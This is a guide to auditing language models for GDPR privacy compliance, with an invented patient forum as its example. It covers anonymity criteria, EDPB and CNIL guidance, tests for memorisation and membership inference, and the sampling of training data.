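# Auditing Language Models for Privacy Under the GDPR and Similar Laws

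## What has to be audited, and under which rules

A privacy audit of a language model checks whether the organisation that builds or runs the model handles people's information as data protection law requires, and documents the result. The European Union's law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It applies to almost any automated operation on information about people, from collection to deletion, and covers organisations outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Other countries have comparable laws. South Korea has amended its law to let people refuse an automated decision that significantly affects them, or ask for an explanation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) welcomed the Korean amendments in November 2026. The EU's national data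 protection authorities agree on common guidance through the EDPB.

The GDPR contains no article on language models. An auditor therefore has to turn general duties into things that someone can measure.

### An invented patient forum

Suppose a company runs an online forum for patients, with 50,000 members who have written 2 million posts, an average of 40 each. The company downloads an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that the developer of such a model lets anyone copy. It then trains the model further on the posts.

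It has two uses in mind for the model. The first is a chatbot that answers members' questions, drawing on what other patients have written. The second, which came up later, is reading new posts and flagging members for staff to review, perhaps because they seem to be in danger or selling medicines.

One forum member writes under a nickname. She mentions a small coastal town, her job at the ferry terminal, her daughter's age, and a rare blood disorder, each in a different thread. None of the posts names her, but a neighbour who read all four would know who she is.

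### The legal terms

Most of the definitions an auditor needs are in Article 4 of the GDPR, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces online in *CHAPTER I*. Article 4(1) defines *personal data* as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if someone can single them out "directly or indirectly", for example by a name, an online identifier such as a nickname, or facts specific to their physical, economic or social identity, including a blood disorder or a connection to a particular ferry terminal.

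The GDPR does not apply to *anonymous data*. Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's preamble, data are anonymous if no one could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology. *Pseudonymised data*, defined in Article 4(5), are still personal data, although in everyday speech they fall between the two. If the forum replaces nicknames with codes and locks the list of codes away, it still holds personal data, because it can reverse the replacement. With free text, it is arguable whether this even counts as pseudonymisation, since the post still mentions the ferry terminal.

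The *controller* (Article 4(7)) decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. Here the controller is the company that runs the forum. A *processor* (Article 4(8)) handles the data on the controller's behalf, as a cloud firm would if it ran the training on the company's instructions. The developer of the downloaded model chose its own purposes and training text, so it is in principle a separate controller for that earlier work.

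Whether a file counts as personal data can depend on these roles. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, contrast two transfers. In the first, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. In the second, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to a research institute that sets its own purposes and does not act for the hospital. The excerpts' status for the institute depends on what the institute itself could find out, so they may be anonymous in its hands while remaining personal data in the hospital's.

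Audits exist because of the *accountability* principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which requires controllers to comply and to be able to demonstrate that they do. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this principle to controllers who claim that a model is anonymous. If an authority reads the documentation and still cannot confirm that the controller took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find a breach of Article 5(2) on that ground, so a controller that was careful but kept no records may still be found in breach.

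*Special categories* are data on health, beliefs, ethnicity, sexuality and similar matters. Article 9 forbids processing them unless one of its exceptions applies. Article 4(15) defines health data broadly, as anything about a person's physical or mental health that reveals their health status. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, and almost every thread on a patient forum contains such an item.

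*Profiling* (Article 4(4)) is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or behaviour. The forum's plan to flag members meets this definition. Article 22 adds safeguards when a decision with serious effects is based on automated processing alone, so whether they apply depends partly on what the staff do with a flag.

A *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) is a written assessment that Article 35 requires before any processing likely to put people at high risk. The article lists large-scale processing of special categories as one such case, so the forum very likely needs one. The *supervisory authority* (Articles 4(21) and 51) is the independent public body that enforces the GDPR in each country, such as the CNIL in France or the Data Protection Commission in Ireland.

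### How posts get into a model

A language model is a neural network that uses a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first *pre-train* it on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The model learns general language skills and picks up a lot of incidental knowledge. Developers then *fine-tune* it for a task by continuing this training on a smaller, specialised collection, such as the forum's 2 million posts.

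*Memorisation* is a model's retention of specific training text, as opposed to general patterns. A prompt designed to extract the text can make the model reproduce it, and sometimes an ordinary prompt can too, even though the weights don't contain a readable copy.

Personal data used in fine-tuning are no safer from memorisation than data used in pre-training. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, lists the use of personal data in fine-tuning among the signs that a model may have memorised some. Once a simple attack has extracted some personal data, the CNIL lets the controller either stop testing and treat all the training data, including fine-tuning text, as equally easy to extract, or try harder attacks, which can show separately how exposed the data from each stage are. Further testing can be worth the effort because the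 safeguards a controller needs depend on whether the model holds publicly accessible data or confidential, sensitive data from fine-tuning.

### Why user-generated text is hard

A hospital database stores names and diagnoses in separate columns, so an engineer can delete the names. Names in a forum post are harder to remove because they appear in the middle of a story, alongside nicknames, misspellings and pets' names.

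The posts also describe people who did not write them. Members write about a sister's miscarriage or a doctor's mistake, and the sister never joined the forum. This complicates the distinction in the EDPB's 2024 opinion between first-party data, which a controller collects from the people concerned, and third-party data, which it gets from somebody else. Under these definitions, the facts about the sister look like third-party data, although the forum would naturally call its archive first-party data. The forum has no account, email address or consent form through which to reach her.

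The EDPB's anonymisation draft defines a "record" as everything in a dataset that someone knows to relate to the same individual, and identification generally gets easier as records gain more attributes and finer detail. If a member wrote 40 posts under one nickname, all 40 belong to one record. An auditor who samples single posts and finds most of them harmless has not measured how easily the 40 posts together could identify the member.

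People also disclose sensitive facts in passing. Someone who asks on a forum whether a capsule contains pork gelatine, and whether the dose can wait until sunset, reveals their religion as well as an illness. A filter that searches for the words "Muslim" or "Jewish" will miss this disclosure.

In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, the EDPB accepts that a developer with a large scraped collection may struggle to determine exactly which personal data it holds and about whom. The duty of accountability still applies, though the EDPB accepts that it is "not obvious" how to meet it in those conditions.

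### Four objects of an audit

An audit can examine the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the decisions that people or software make with its output. Under the EU's AI Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface, and the EDPB adopts this distinction. For the forum, the system includes the chat window, the instructions sent to the model with each question, any filter on the answers, and the logs.

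Keeping the four apart matters because a good result for one often does not carry over to another. A filter that strips names from the chatbot's answers helps against curious members, but not against someone who obtains the weights and runs the model without the filter. Conversely, the CNIL accepts that a model can contain personal data while use of the system built around it falls outside the GDPR, provided that the system is protected well enough and attack tests on it confirm this.

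Even if the model were perfectly anonymous, the GDPR would still apply to the symptoms that members type into the chatbot. Decisions need a separate audit because a model can reveal nothing from its training data and still flag the wrong people.

### Who audits, and with what access

What an auditor can find depends on what the auditor can touch. There are roughly four levels.

- With *text queries*, a tester types prompts and reads the answers, as any user could.
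- With *output probabilities*, the tester also sees how likely the model rated each possible next word, and can measure whether a given post is suspiciously unsurprising to it.
- With the *weights*, the tester can run the model privately, as often as they like and without the system's filters, and can inspect the parameters themselves. The CNIL uses the usual security term for attacks from this position, "white-box".
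- With the *training data*, the tester can check whether a plausible sentence about a woman at a ferry terminal is a leak or an invention.

A controller auditing its own model usually has the best access. The forum has the weights, the probabilities and its 2 million posts. It probably lacks the developer's pre-training text, which is seldom released with open weights, so it depends on the developer's documentation for that stage. A company that rents a closed model over the internet has less access. It can query the model, sometimes see probabilities, and examine any fine-tuning data it supplied.

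An outside auditor's contract determines what they can examine, which may be everything or only documents. The EDPB asks authorities to look for document-based audits, internal or external, which can consist of code review reports and a theoretical justification of the chosen safeguards. Such an audit does not examine the model itself. A journalist or academic without a contract can test only the public chatbot.

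Under the GDPR's *Article 58 Powers*, a supervisory authority can carry out data protection audits, order a controller or processor to hand over information, and obtain access to premises and to all the personal data it needs for its work. Much contact with authorities is milder. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary form of supervision, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies bring products to the Irish authority before launch and it tries to influence the design. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the authority dealt with companies in this way on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. In either setting, the authority is likely to start from the controller's own documentation, so the rest of the process depends largely on the quality of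 the internal audit.

When auditors have limited access to a model, finding no training text is much weaker evidence than finding some. The CNIL treats memorisation as shown if a few quick prompts bring out training text, but does not treat it as ruled out if they bring out nothing. Both the CNIL and the EDPB also want an assessment of a model's anonymity to consider direct access to the model, including by people who were never supposed to have it, so the forum cannot limit its assessment to the chatbot on the grounds that outsiders never see the weights. Keeping the weights in-house makes identification less likely and can justify lighter testing than a public release would need, but it does not settle whether the model is anonymous.

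### Which rules bind

The sources an auditor will cite differ in legal force. The GDPR is binding and applies directly in every member state, and rulings of the Court of Justice settle what it means. EDPB opinions and guidelines, which interpret the law, rank below both. National authorities should take "utmost account" of the 2024 opinion when they investigate, but a court may read the law differently. National how-to sheets such as the CNIL's are advice. An auditor can depart from one with a good reason, though a French controller who does so should expect the CNIL to ask for that reason.

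The two EDPB drafts are weaker still for now. The Board adopted both on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, as the GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping* noted. It had finalised neither as of early December 2026. Until the anonymisation guidelines are final, the formal reference on that subject is a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. The new guidelines are meant to replace that opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

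The gap is smaller in practice. The draft's most important idea, that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, comes from the Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, which is binding whatever happens to the draft. The Board also does not expect controllers to redo assessments they completed under the 2014 opinion before the new guidelines appeared, although it calls periodic reassessment good practice.

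The EDPB's scraping draft covers data that an organisation scrapes from external sources, but not the organisation's own data. It would apply to an AI company that copied the forum's posts from the web. It does not directly address the forum's use of its own archive, which remains subject to the GDPR. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal may change the GDPR itself. The proposal was still going through the legislative process on 3 December 2026, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a newsletter column from an association of privacy professionals.

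### The steps in order

The steps below start with the data and end with the decisions. The early steps determine what to test for later, because nobody can judge a leak without knowing what was in the posts and what would count as identifying someone.

| Step | Question for the forum | Object |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Who is the controller, and which data, model, system and decisions are involved? | All four |
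| 2. Anonymity test | What result would count as identifying a person? | Training data, model |
| 3. Data and legal basis | What is in the posts, and what entitles the forum to train on them? | Training data |
| 4. Anonymised text | Can someone still pick out a member once the names are gone? | Training data |
| 5. Extraction | Does the model give back text from the posts? | Model, system |
| 6. Membership inference | Can a tester tell whose posts went into the training? | Model, system |
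| 7. Inference about writers | What can the model work out about a person from their writing? | Model, system |
| 8. Profiling and decisions | Whom does the model flag, how often wrongly, and what do staff do next? | Decisions |
| 9. Individual rights | Can people get access, object, correct and erase, and does erasure reach the model? | All four |
| 10. Written decision | Does the evidence support going ahead, and when must the forum test again? | All four |

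## Turning the legal test of anonymity into measurable questions

Before testing the forum's data or its model, the auditor has to decide what result would count as identifying a person. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, this depends on the means reasonably likely to be used "either by the controller or by another person", but the recital doesn't specify who that other person is. If it can be anyone in the world, data that one organisation can trace to a person are personal data for everyone. On a narrower reading, the phrase covers only people who could plausibly get access to the data and identify someone, so the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Court of Justice moved towards the narrower reading over about nine years, and that reading determines which attacks an auditor has to simulate.

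### Whose means count

Patrick Breyer sued Germany because federal websites stored their visitors' internet addresses. Such an address can change from one connection to the next, and only the visitor's internet provider knows who had it at a given moment. In *Breyer*, the Court held that the address is personal data for the website's operator if the operator has legal means of getting the provider's information (press release, *The operator of a website may have a legitimate interest*, 2016). The judgment also set the threshold still used to decide which means count. According to SCL's *Breyer*, a legal commentary, a means does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification "appears in reality to be insignificant".

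*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release. According to the EDPB, the Court reasoned that press releases are meant for journalists, some of whom have research skills well beyond the average person's, so the assessment of identifiability had to account for those skills. If the forum publishes anything drawn from its posts, it can't judge anonymity by whether a casual reader could identify someone.

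The Court gave the clearest statement in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (*Case C-413/23 P*). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had gathered comments in a procedure on compensating a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with an alphanumeric code in place of each author's name. *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, by the law firm William Fry, explains that Deloitte had no access to the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, argued that the comments were personal data for Deloitte too.

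The Court disagreed with that absolute position. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* quotes its ruling that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If a recipient has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify who wrote the comments, they can be anonymous for that recipient. The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people about recipients, because that duty arises when the controller collects the data. At that point the comments were personal data for the SRB, even if they were later anonymous for Deloitte.

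Suppose the forum replaces nicknames with codes and sends its posts to a university group that chooses its own research questions. The posts remain personal data for the forum, which must tell its members about the transfer. Whether they are also personal data for the university depends on whether its researchers could identify members and on who might receive the posts next. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, if the university is reasonably likely to pass the posts to someone who may be able to identify members, the posts are personal data for that recipient and, indirectly, for the university.

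### Listing the people who might identify a member

Under the draft's definition, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, several people on a street wear black suits and several walk dogs, but only one does both, so the combination identifies that person. The ferry worker's details single her out in the same way.

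An auditor therefore needs a list of people to test against, starting from the question of whom the data are meant to be anonymous for. The EDPB's candidates include rogue employees, friends, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals, though an audit need not consider all of them every time. The draft is fairly strict about what these people can do:

- Hired help counts. If a business partner cannot run a re-identification technique but could easily pay someone who can, the technique is within the partner's means.
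- Lack of motive is a weak excuse, because motives change and people also identify others by accident.
- The auditor may assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches in comparable situations.
- A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition. It can only support technical measures.

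In one of the draft's examples, the same data are anonymous for one party and personal for another. A media company shares data with a local authority but keeps the information that would reveal who the data are about on its own servers. The authority cannot legally access those servers, so the data are anonymous for the authority. Hackers abroad could intercept the data and also break into the company's outdated systems, so the data are personal for them. The company decides to upgrade its security and test again.

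Identifying information can also come from people who never receive the data. *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou's October 2026 analysis of genomic data, points out that even when relatives are excluded as recipients, their genetic information may still be a means of identifying someone. The forum has a milder version of this problem, since a member's sister may have written about the same hospital stay on a public blog.

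### Contextual or simplified

The draft offers two ways to use such a list. One, the *contextual approach*, assesses each relevant person or organisation separately, according to what they can access and are reasonably likely to do. It follows the legal standard exactly, but an assessor who overlooks what one neighbour knows will wrongly declare the data anonymous, so the EDPB recommends safety margins.

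The *simplified approach* ignores differences between attackers and tests whether identification is possible with the access, information and resources that any of them might have. It may lead to the opposite error, treating anonymous data as personal. It isn't a second legal standard, and a complainant can't prove a breach merely by showing that data fail it. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and moving to the contextual one if that reveals a workable attack.

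The contextual approach can let an organisation disregard many risks of identification. In another of the draft's examples, a research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses with sex, year of birth and a shortened postcode. A relative who knew that a patient was in the table could work out the diagnosis. The institute accepts that the table might leak, but it judges a leak extremely unlikely to reach people who know the patients, so it leaves those people out of its assessment. The forum cannot use this reasoning for its chatbot, because anyone can join a patient forum, including a patient's neighbours, and they could question the chatbot without a leak.

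Under either approach, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every individual in it. If one of the forum's 50,000 members does not meet this test, the forum must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles that member's data separately.

### The three criteria

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party asked whether anyone could single out a person in a dataset, link records about them, or infer information about them. The 2026 draft keeps these three questions but defines them more tightly.

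A dataset meets *No Record Isolation* if no combination of attribute values in it is unique to one person. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) gives the example of a staff dataset without names, in which only one person is a part-time director in the legal department within a certain salary band. An auditor can usually check this from the dataset alone. Free text often fails the criterion because a person's record includes everything they are known to have written.

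A dataset meets the *No Linkage* criterion if nobody can link a record in it, "with certainty or high likelihood", to a record about the same person in another dataset (Stephenson Harwood, *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). A shop that deletes customers' names but keeps postcode, product category and purchase date will fail if a partner's loyalty database holds the same details with names attached. Blurring the details is an unreliable remedy because, the EDPB warns, it is typically difficult to tell whether the inaccuracies are large enough to prevent a match.

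Data meets the *No Inference* criterion if nobody can draw a *specific and meaningful* inference from it. Totals can fail this criterion as easily as individual records can. For example, if a company's six engineers earn €550,000 together and the five in one team earn €480,000, anyone who sees both totals can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

Data that pass all three criteria may be regarded as anonymous. Data that fail any of them need further checks, because a record can be unique without anyone being able to tell whose it is. The auditor checks whether the isolated record, alone or combined with the data it links to, lets a relevant person single someone out. The auditor tests linked data against the three criteria again.

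This scheme fits language models unevenly because, as the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models recognises, they usually contain no records that someone could isolate or link, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships. The 2026 draft therefore deals with AI models under No Inference, where the risk is that someone prompts a model with what they already know about a person and learns something new. For the forum, it makes sense to test the posts and any text the model outputs against all three criteria, and to focus on inference when testing the weights.

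### Whether an inference rests on the person's own data

Useful models draw inferences all the time, so the qualifiers "specific" and "meaningful" matter. An inference is specific if it relates to a single identified or identifiable individual. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under test, and be unobtainable from general knowledge or population data. The EDPB gives the example of a bank whose anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes tend not to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new applicant who was never in the records. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't make the old records personal data.

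Paragraph 71 of the draft gives three ways to show whether an inference relies on someone's data. The ideal is to trace how the inference came about, but this is rarely feasible in a model with 8 billion parameters. If the original data no longer exist, the controller can argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge. The intermediate option is a comparison, which suits language models best and is written in symbols in footnote 43.

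Let D be the original data and A the process that turns them into the thing under test, so that A(D) is the model trained on all the posts. Let D′ be a copy of D without any data relating to one person. Let S be a property of that person, such as having a rare blood disorder, and let z stand for whatever the attacker already knows. The auditor compares two probabilities:

P(S | A(D), z) and P(S | A(D′), z)

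Nothing in D′ relates to the person, so an inference that works equally well with A(D′) cannot depend on their data and must come from the population at large. An inference that works only with A(D) relies on the person's data.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tester gives both models the ferry worker's town, job and daughter's age, and asks about the worker's health. The model trained with her data gives her actual disorder a probability of 64%, and the model trained without her data gives it 2%. That inference relies on her data, and a rare disorder can affect how others treat her. The tester then asks whether she often feels tired. Both models put the probability at about 70%, because tiredness is common among the forum's patients. This inference does not count against the model's anonymity, but the statement about her tiredness is still personal data, and the GDPR applies to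 anyone who uses it.

The comparison is simple on paper and easy to get wrong.

- D′ must lack all data relating to her, including other members' posts about her. An auditor who removes only her own 40 posts leaves some of her data in both models, which narrows the gap and makes the result look safer than it is.
- The forum starts from a model that somebody else trained. If that developer had already scraped the forum, her posts affect both versions. The comparison then measures only what the fine-tuning added.
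- Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the texts, so two models trained on identical data will differ a little. The auditor needs several runs on each side to know how large a gap chance alone can produce.

The forum also cannot retrain its model 50,000 times, once for each member. It could train perhaps 20 models, each on a random half of the members, so that about ten models are trained on a given member's own posts and about ten are not. Each of these models would learn from less data than the real one, and posts about a member by others would still need separate handling. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much one person's data can change the result.

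### Two routes out of a model

The EDPB's 2024 opinion sets two conditions that a model must meet to count as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, whether intentionally or not. Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a low average likelihood across people is not enough.

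Direct extraction includes deducing data from the model itself with little or no use of the query interface. A filter on the chatbot's answers therefore only helps prevent people from obtaining data through queries.

A model cannot be anonymous if it was fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice or built to answer questions about named people with data from its training set. If the forum wants its chatbot to report what a particular member took for her anaemia, the forum doesn't need an attack test to know that the model isn't anonymous.

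For other models trained on personal data, the EDPB expects authorities to assume that a thorough evaluation is necessary. Its list of attacks to test includes membership inference, attribute inference (working out a person's characteristics), regurgitation of training text, and model inversion (working back from a model's outputs to its training data). Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried.

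Neither the opinion nor the 2026 draft sets a numerical threshold for "insignificant" risk or a unit for measuring it, and the choice of unit can change the verdict. Suppose the forum's chatbot answers 20,000 questions a week and one answer in a million reveals a member's illness. The risk per answer looks negligible, but the chatbot gives about 1.04 million answers a year, so the forum should expect about one member to be exposed annually.

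If a tester sends 10,000 independent prompts and finds no leak, the usual 95% upper limit on the leak rate is still about 3 in 10,000. At 20,000 questions a week, that limit would allow about six leaks a week, even if the test prompts resemble real use. The forum would need to test far more prompts, or aim them at the most likely leaks, before it could call the risk insignificant.

The law also doesn't specify how much effort to assume the attacker will make or how close a recovered text must be to the truth. The draft requires only that results be sufficiently close, with sufficient confidence "in the circumstances at hand", to tell people apart and treat them differently. The forum has to choose its own limits, preferably per person, over a stated period and against a stated attacker. It should write them down before testing, because people who choose a limit afterwards tend to set it just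 above the result.

### Counting confident hits

Paragraph 87 of the draft most directly affects how an auditor scores a test. The EDPB states there that a technique can succeed "even if it only succeeds against a single individual in a larger dataset". In Example 20, an attacker infers the salaries of everyone in a big organisation. The inference succeeds for one employee, but the attacker can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that this does not violate No Inference.

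The example is awkwardly worded because the phrase "significant confidence" also describes the one successful inference. The sensible reading is that a correct guess doesn't identify anyone unless the attacker has some reason to trust it more than the wrong guesses.

Average accuracy hides this difference. Suppose that half of the forum's 50,000 members have taken antidepressants, and that two attacks on its model each guess which members have. The first attack is right 51% of the time, with no indication of which guesses are more reliable. The second is no better than a coin toss for 49,990 members, but it marks its other ten guesses as certain, and all ten are right. The second attack has a lower average accuracy, 50.01%, but it reveals whether ten particular people have taken antidepressants, while the first gives the attacker little to act on against anyone.

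The opposite mistake is to count lucky guesses. If an attacker guesses a diagnosis for each of 50,000 members, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right each time, about 50 guesses will be correct by luck. The auditor can identify those 50 because she has the answers, but the attacker can't tell them apart from the wrong guesses.

A test therefore has to record how confident the attack was in each guess. The tester sets a confidence threshold before looking at the answers, counts only the guesses above it, and reports how many there were, how many were right and how many different people they concerned. Running the same attack on people whose data were not in the training set shows how many correct guesses to expect without that data. How reliable the confident guesses must be depends on what someone could do with them. An employer might turn down an applicant on a 70% suspicion of serious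 illness, so even an uncertain guess can change how a person is treated.

### Whether weights can hold personal data at all

In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, which would have made much of this testing unnecessary. A model splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and after training it keeps only numerical relationships between them. In the authority's view, these lack the link to a particular person that an internet address or another identifier has, and the fact that a model sometimes reproduces training text does not prove otherwise. Storing a model would then not count as processing personal data, and people could demand access to or erasure of personal data in the surrounding system's inputs and outputs, but not in the model's weights.

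The EDPB took a different view five months later, saying that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read, if software can recover it. Veale, Binns and Edwards had argued in 2018, in a paper that the EDPB cites, that some models could count as personal data because attacks can partly reverse the training.

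The EDPB's argument is stronger. A word processor also stores a letter as numbers, but that does not mean the letter contains no personal data. The test is whether somebody can extract the information by reasonable means. Still, Hamburg was right to resist the idea that training on personal data permanently makes a model personal data. The EDPB says such models are not always anonymous, which leaves room for some that are. Under the *SRB* ruling, a model can also be anonymous for one holder and not for another.

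Both views require the forum to audit its chatbot's answers. They differ on the model's weights, which matters, for example, when the forum wants to give a partner a copy or when a member demands erasure. Because the opinion is influential with authorities, a forum that relies on the Hamburg paper to skip testing the weights takes a considerable legal risk.

### Too burdensome or too permissive

Most of the published criticism of the 2026 draft comes from people who find it hard to use. The Substack writer digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, welcomes the contextual approach but calls the draft "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". In digidata's view, the draft names no recognised method that a small company or hospital could follow and then rely on. It lists many possible attackers but gives little guidance on when each one matters. It also gives too little credit for contracts,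 logging and audited access, and leaves unclear how often data must be reassessed and who must do so after the data have changed hands. Stephenson Harwood finds the draft stricter in several respects than many organisations' current practice.

The complaint about missing methods is fair, especially for language models, for which the draft offers one paragraph on prompting and no worked example. The complaint about attackers is weaker, since the EDPB lets the facts of each case determine which attackers to consider. In *Anonymous or not?* (2026), the law firm Freshfields expects the substance of the draft to stay the same after the consultation, so organisations have little reason to wait for an easier version.

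In May 2026 the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), wrote a letter about a European Commission plan to make Google share search data with competitors. The letter accepts that anonymisation under the law behind the plan concerns only the person who made the search, while the GDPR continues to protect anyone else in the data. Peter Craddock, a Brussels lawyer, argues that the board held the Commission to a looser standard than it set for everyone else in July, according to *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026). Talus did warn that the plan's measures might not suffice for anonymisation under the GDPR elsewhere. The forum would be unwise to copy them, particularly because its posts often mention relatives and doctors who never signed up.

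Critics on the other side fear that if the test depends on who holds the data, companies can escape the law by passing personal data around. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, by the same writer in digidata, dismisses much of civil society's response to *SRB* as "legally poor". The draft closes the most obvious route for such evasion by treating a contractor's copy like the controller's own, and the rule on onward transfers closes another.

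The worry is more justified where the contextual approach relies on predictions. The research institute in the EDPB's example kept its table outside the GDPR partly by predicting that certain people would not see a leak, and no test can confirm such a prediction beforehand. An auditor can at least record the prediction as an assumption and calculate what would follow if it were wrong.

### From legal criterion to test

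The forum can turn the legal tests into the following measurements. It is responsible for setting and defending the limits that count as a pass.

| Legal criterion | Measurable question | Test | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | How many members have a combination of details that no other member shares? | List the details in each member's complete posts and compare members | Number and share of unique members |
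| No Linkage | Can a tester match a member's posts to a record about them elsewhere? | Match posts against outside profiles for which the auditor knows the right answers | Confident matches, and the share that are correct |
| No Inference: reliance on the person's data | Does a claim about a member work better when their data were in the training set? | Compare A(D) with A(D′) over several training runs | Gap in probability for each person, with the largest gaps listed |
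| No Inference: membership | Can a tester tell whose posts were in the training set? | Membership inference on members and comparable outsiders | Correct hits at a very low rate of false alarms |
| Direct extraction insignificantly likely | Can someone who has the weights recover personal data? | Attacks with full access to the model | Number of people exposed at a stated level of effort |
| Disclosure through queries insignificantly likely | Do the chatbot's answers reveal members' data? | Ordinary and hostile prompts, with answers checked against the posts | Leaks per million answers, with an upper confidence limit, and number of people exposed |
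| Insignificant for any data subject | Who is the least protected member? | Separate results for each person, including those with rare illnesses | Worst individual result |
| Means reasonably likely to be used | What would a successful attack require of each person on the list? | Record the time, money, access and outside information that each attack used | Cost per confident, correct hit |

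## Checking the training data and the legal basis for using it

Most of the tests in this audit involve a comparison with the training text. For example, a tester who extracts a sentence about a ferry worker from the model has to check whether it appears in the forum's posts. The forum's right to train on the posts also depends on what they contain. The auditor therefore examines the data before testing the model. All figures for the forum below are invented.

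### Listing every source

The auditor starts with the file that the training software will read. Text usually passes through several scripts between an archive and that file, and any of them can add or drop something. Each item in the file should be traceable to a source. For each source, the auditor records who wrote the text, who collected it and when, what the writers knew about its use, and which filters were applied to it.

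Even a simple archive tends to have more sources than its owner expects.

| Source | Who wrote it | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.88 million posts written on the forum | Members | The privacy notices in force when they wrote |
| 120,000 posts from an older forum that the company bought in 2019 | Members who moved with it | The sale contract and the old forum's promises to its users |
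| Articles and doctors' letters pasted into posts | Journalists, doctors, relatives | A search for long passages that also appear elsewhere |
| 300,000 threads that the company would like to copy from a public health board | Strangers | Collection criteria and the log of the copying |
| The downloaded model's original training text | Mostly unknown | The developer's documentation |

The auditor separates the members' own text from everything else because different rules apply. The EDPB's 2024 opinion is the main guide for the forum's own archive, and the EDPB's 2026 draft on scraping covers the threads from the health board. The duty to inform people also differs. Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned, and Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else. Only Article 14 has an exception for disproportionate effort.

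### Estimating what the posts contain

A random sample of 2,000 posts gives a usable estimate of how many of the 2 million posts contain direct identifiers, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Two people read each sampled post separately and mark the identifiers, following written rules on questions such as whether a doctor's surname counts. They settle their disagreements afterwards.

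They find a direct identifier in 164 posts, or 8.2%. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n posts is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 0.61 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 7.0 to 9.4%. Roughly 164,000 of the 2 million posts therefore contain a direct identifier, with a plausible range of 140,000 to 188,000.

A filter that catches 95% of those posts leaves about 8,200. The 95% figure needs its own evidence, since a supplier may have measured it on news articles, where names are capitalized and spelled correctly. The auditor can run the filter on the 164 posts that the readers marked. If it misses eight, it catches about 95% of them, but allowing for chance, eight misses in 2,000 posts are compatible with anything from about 4,000 to 16,000 misses in the whole archive. Marking more posts would narrow that range.

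Counting posts also doesn't show how many people the filter fails to protect. If the 8,200 remaining posts were distributed at random among the 50,000 members, they would expose about 7,600 people. If they came mostly from a few hundred members who sign everything with their full name, far fewer people would be exposed, but each in many more posts. The auditor should report both the number of posts and the number of people, because the legal test of anonymity has to hold for every individual.

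The readers also mark special-category data. They find health information about an identifiable or possibly identifiable person in 1,460 of the 2,000 posts (73%), which corresponds to about 1.46 million posts in the archive. They find no bank details, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.15%, so up to about 3,000 posts in the archive could still contain some.

A simple random sample also includes very few posts from small sections of a forum. A section on HIV with 4,000 posts would contribute about four posts to the sample. The auditor should draw extra posts from such sections and give those posts less weight when estimating the total.

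### An audit of a web-scraped dataset

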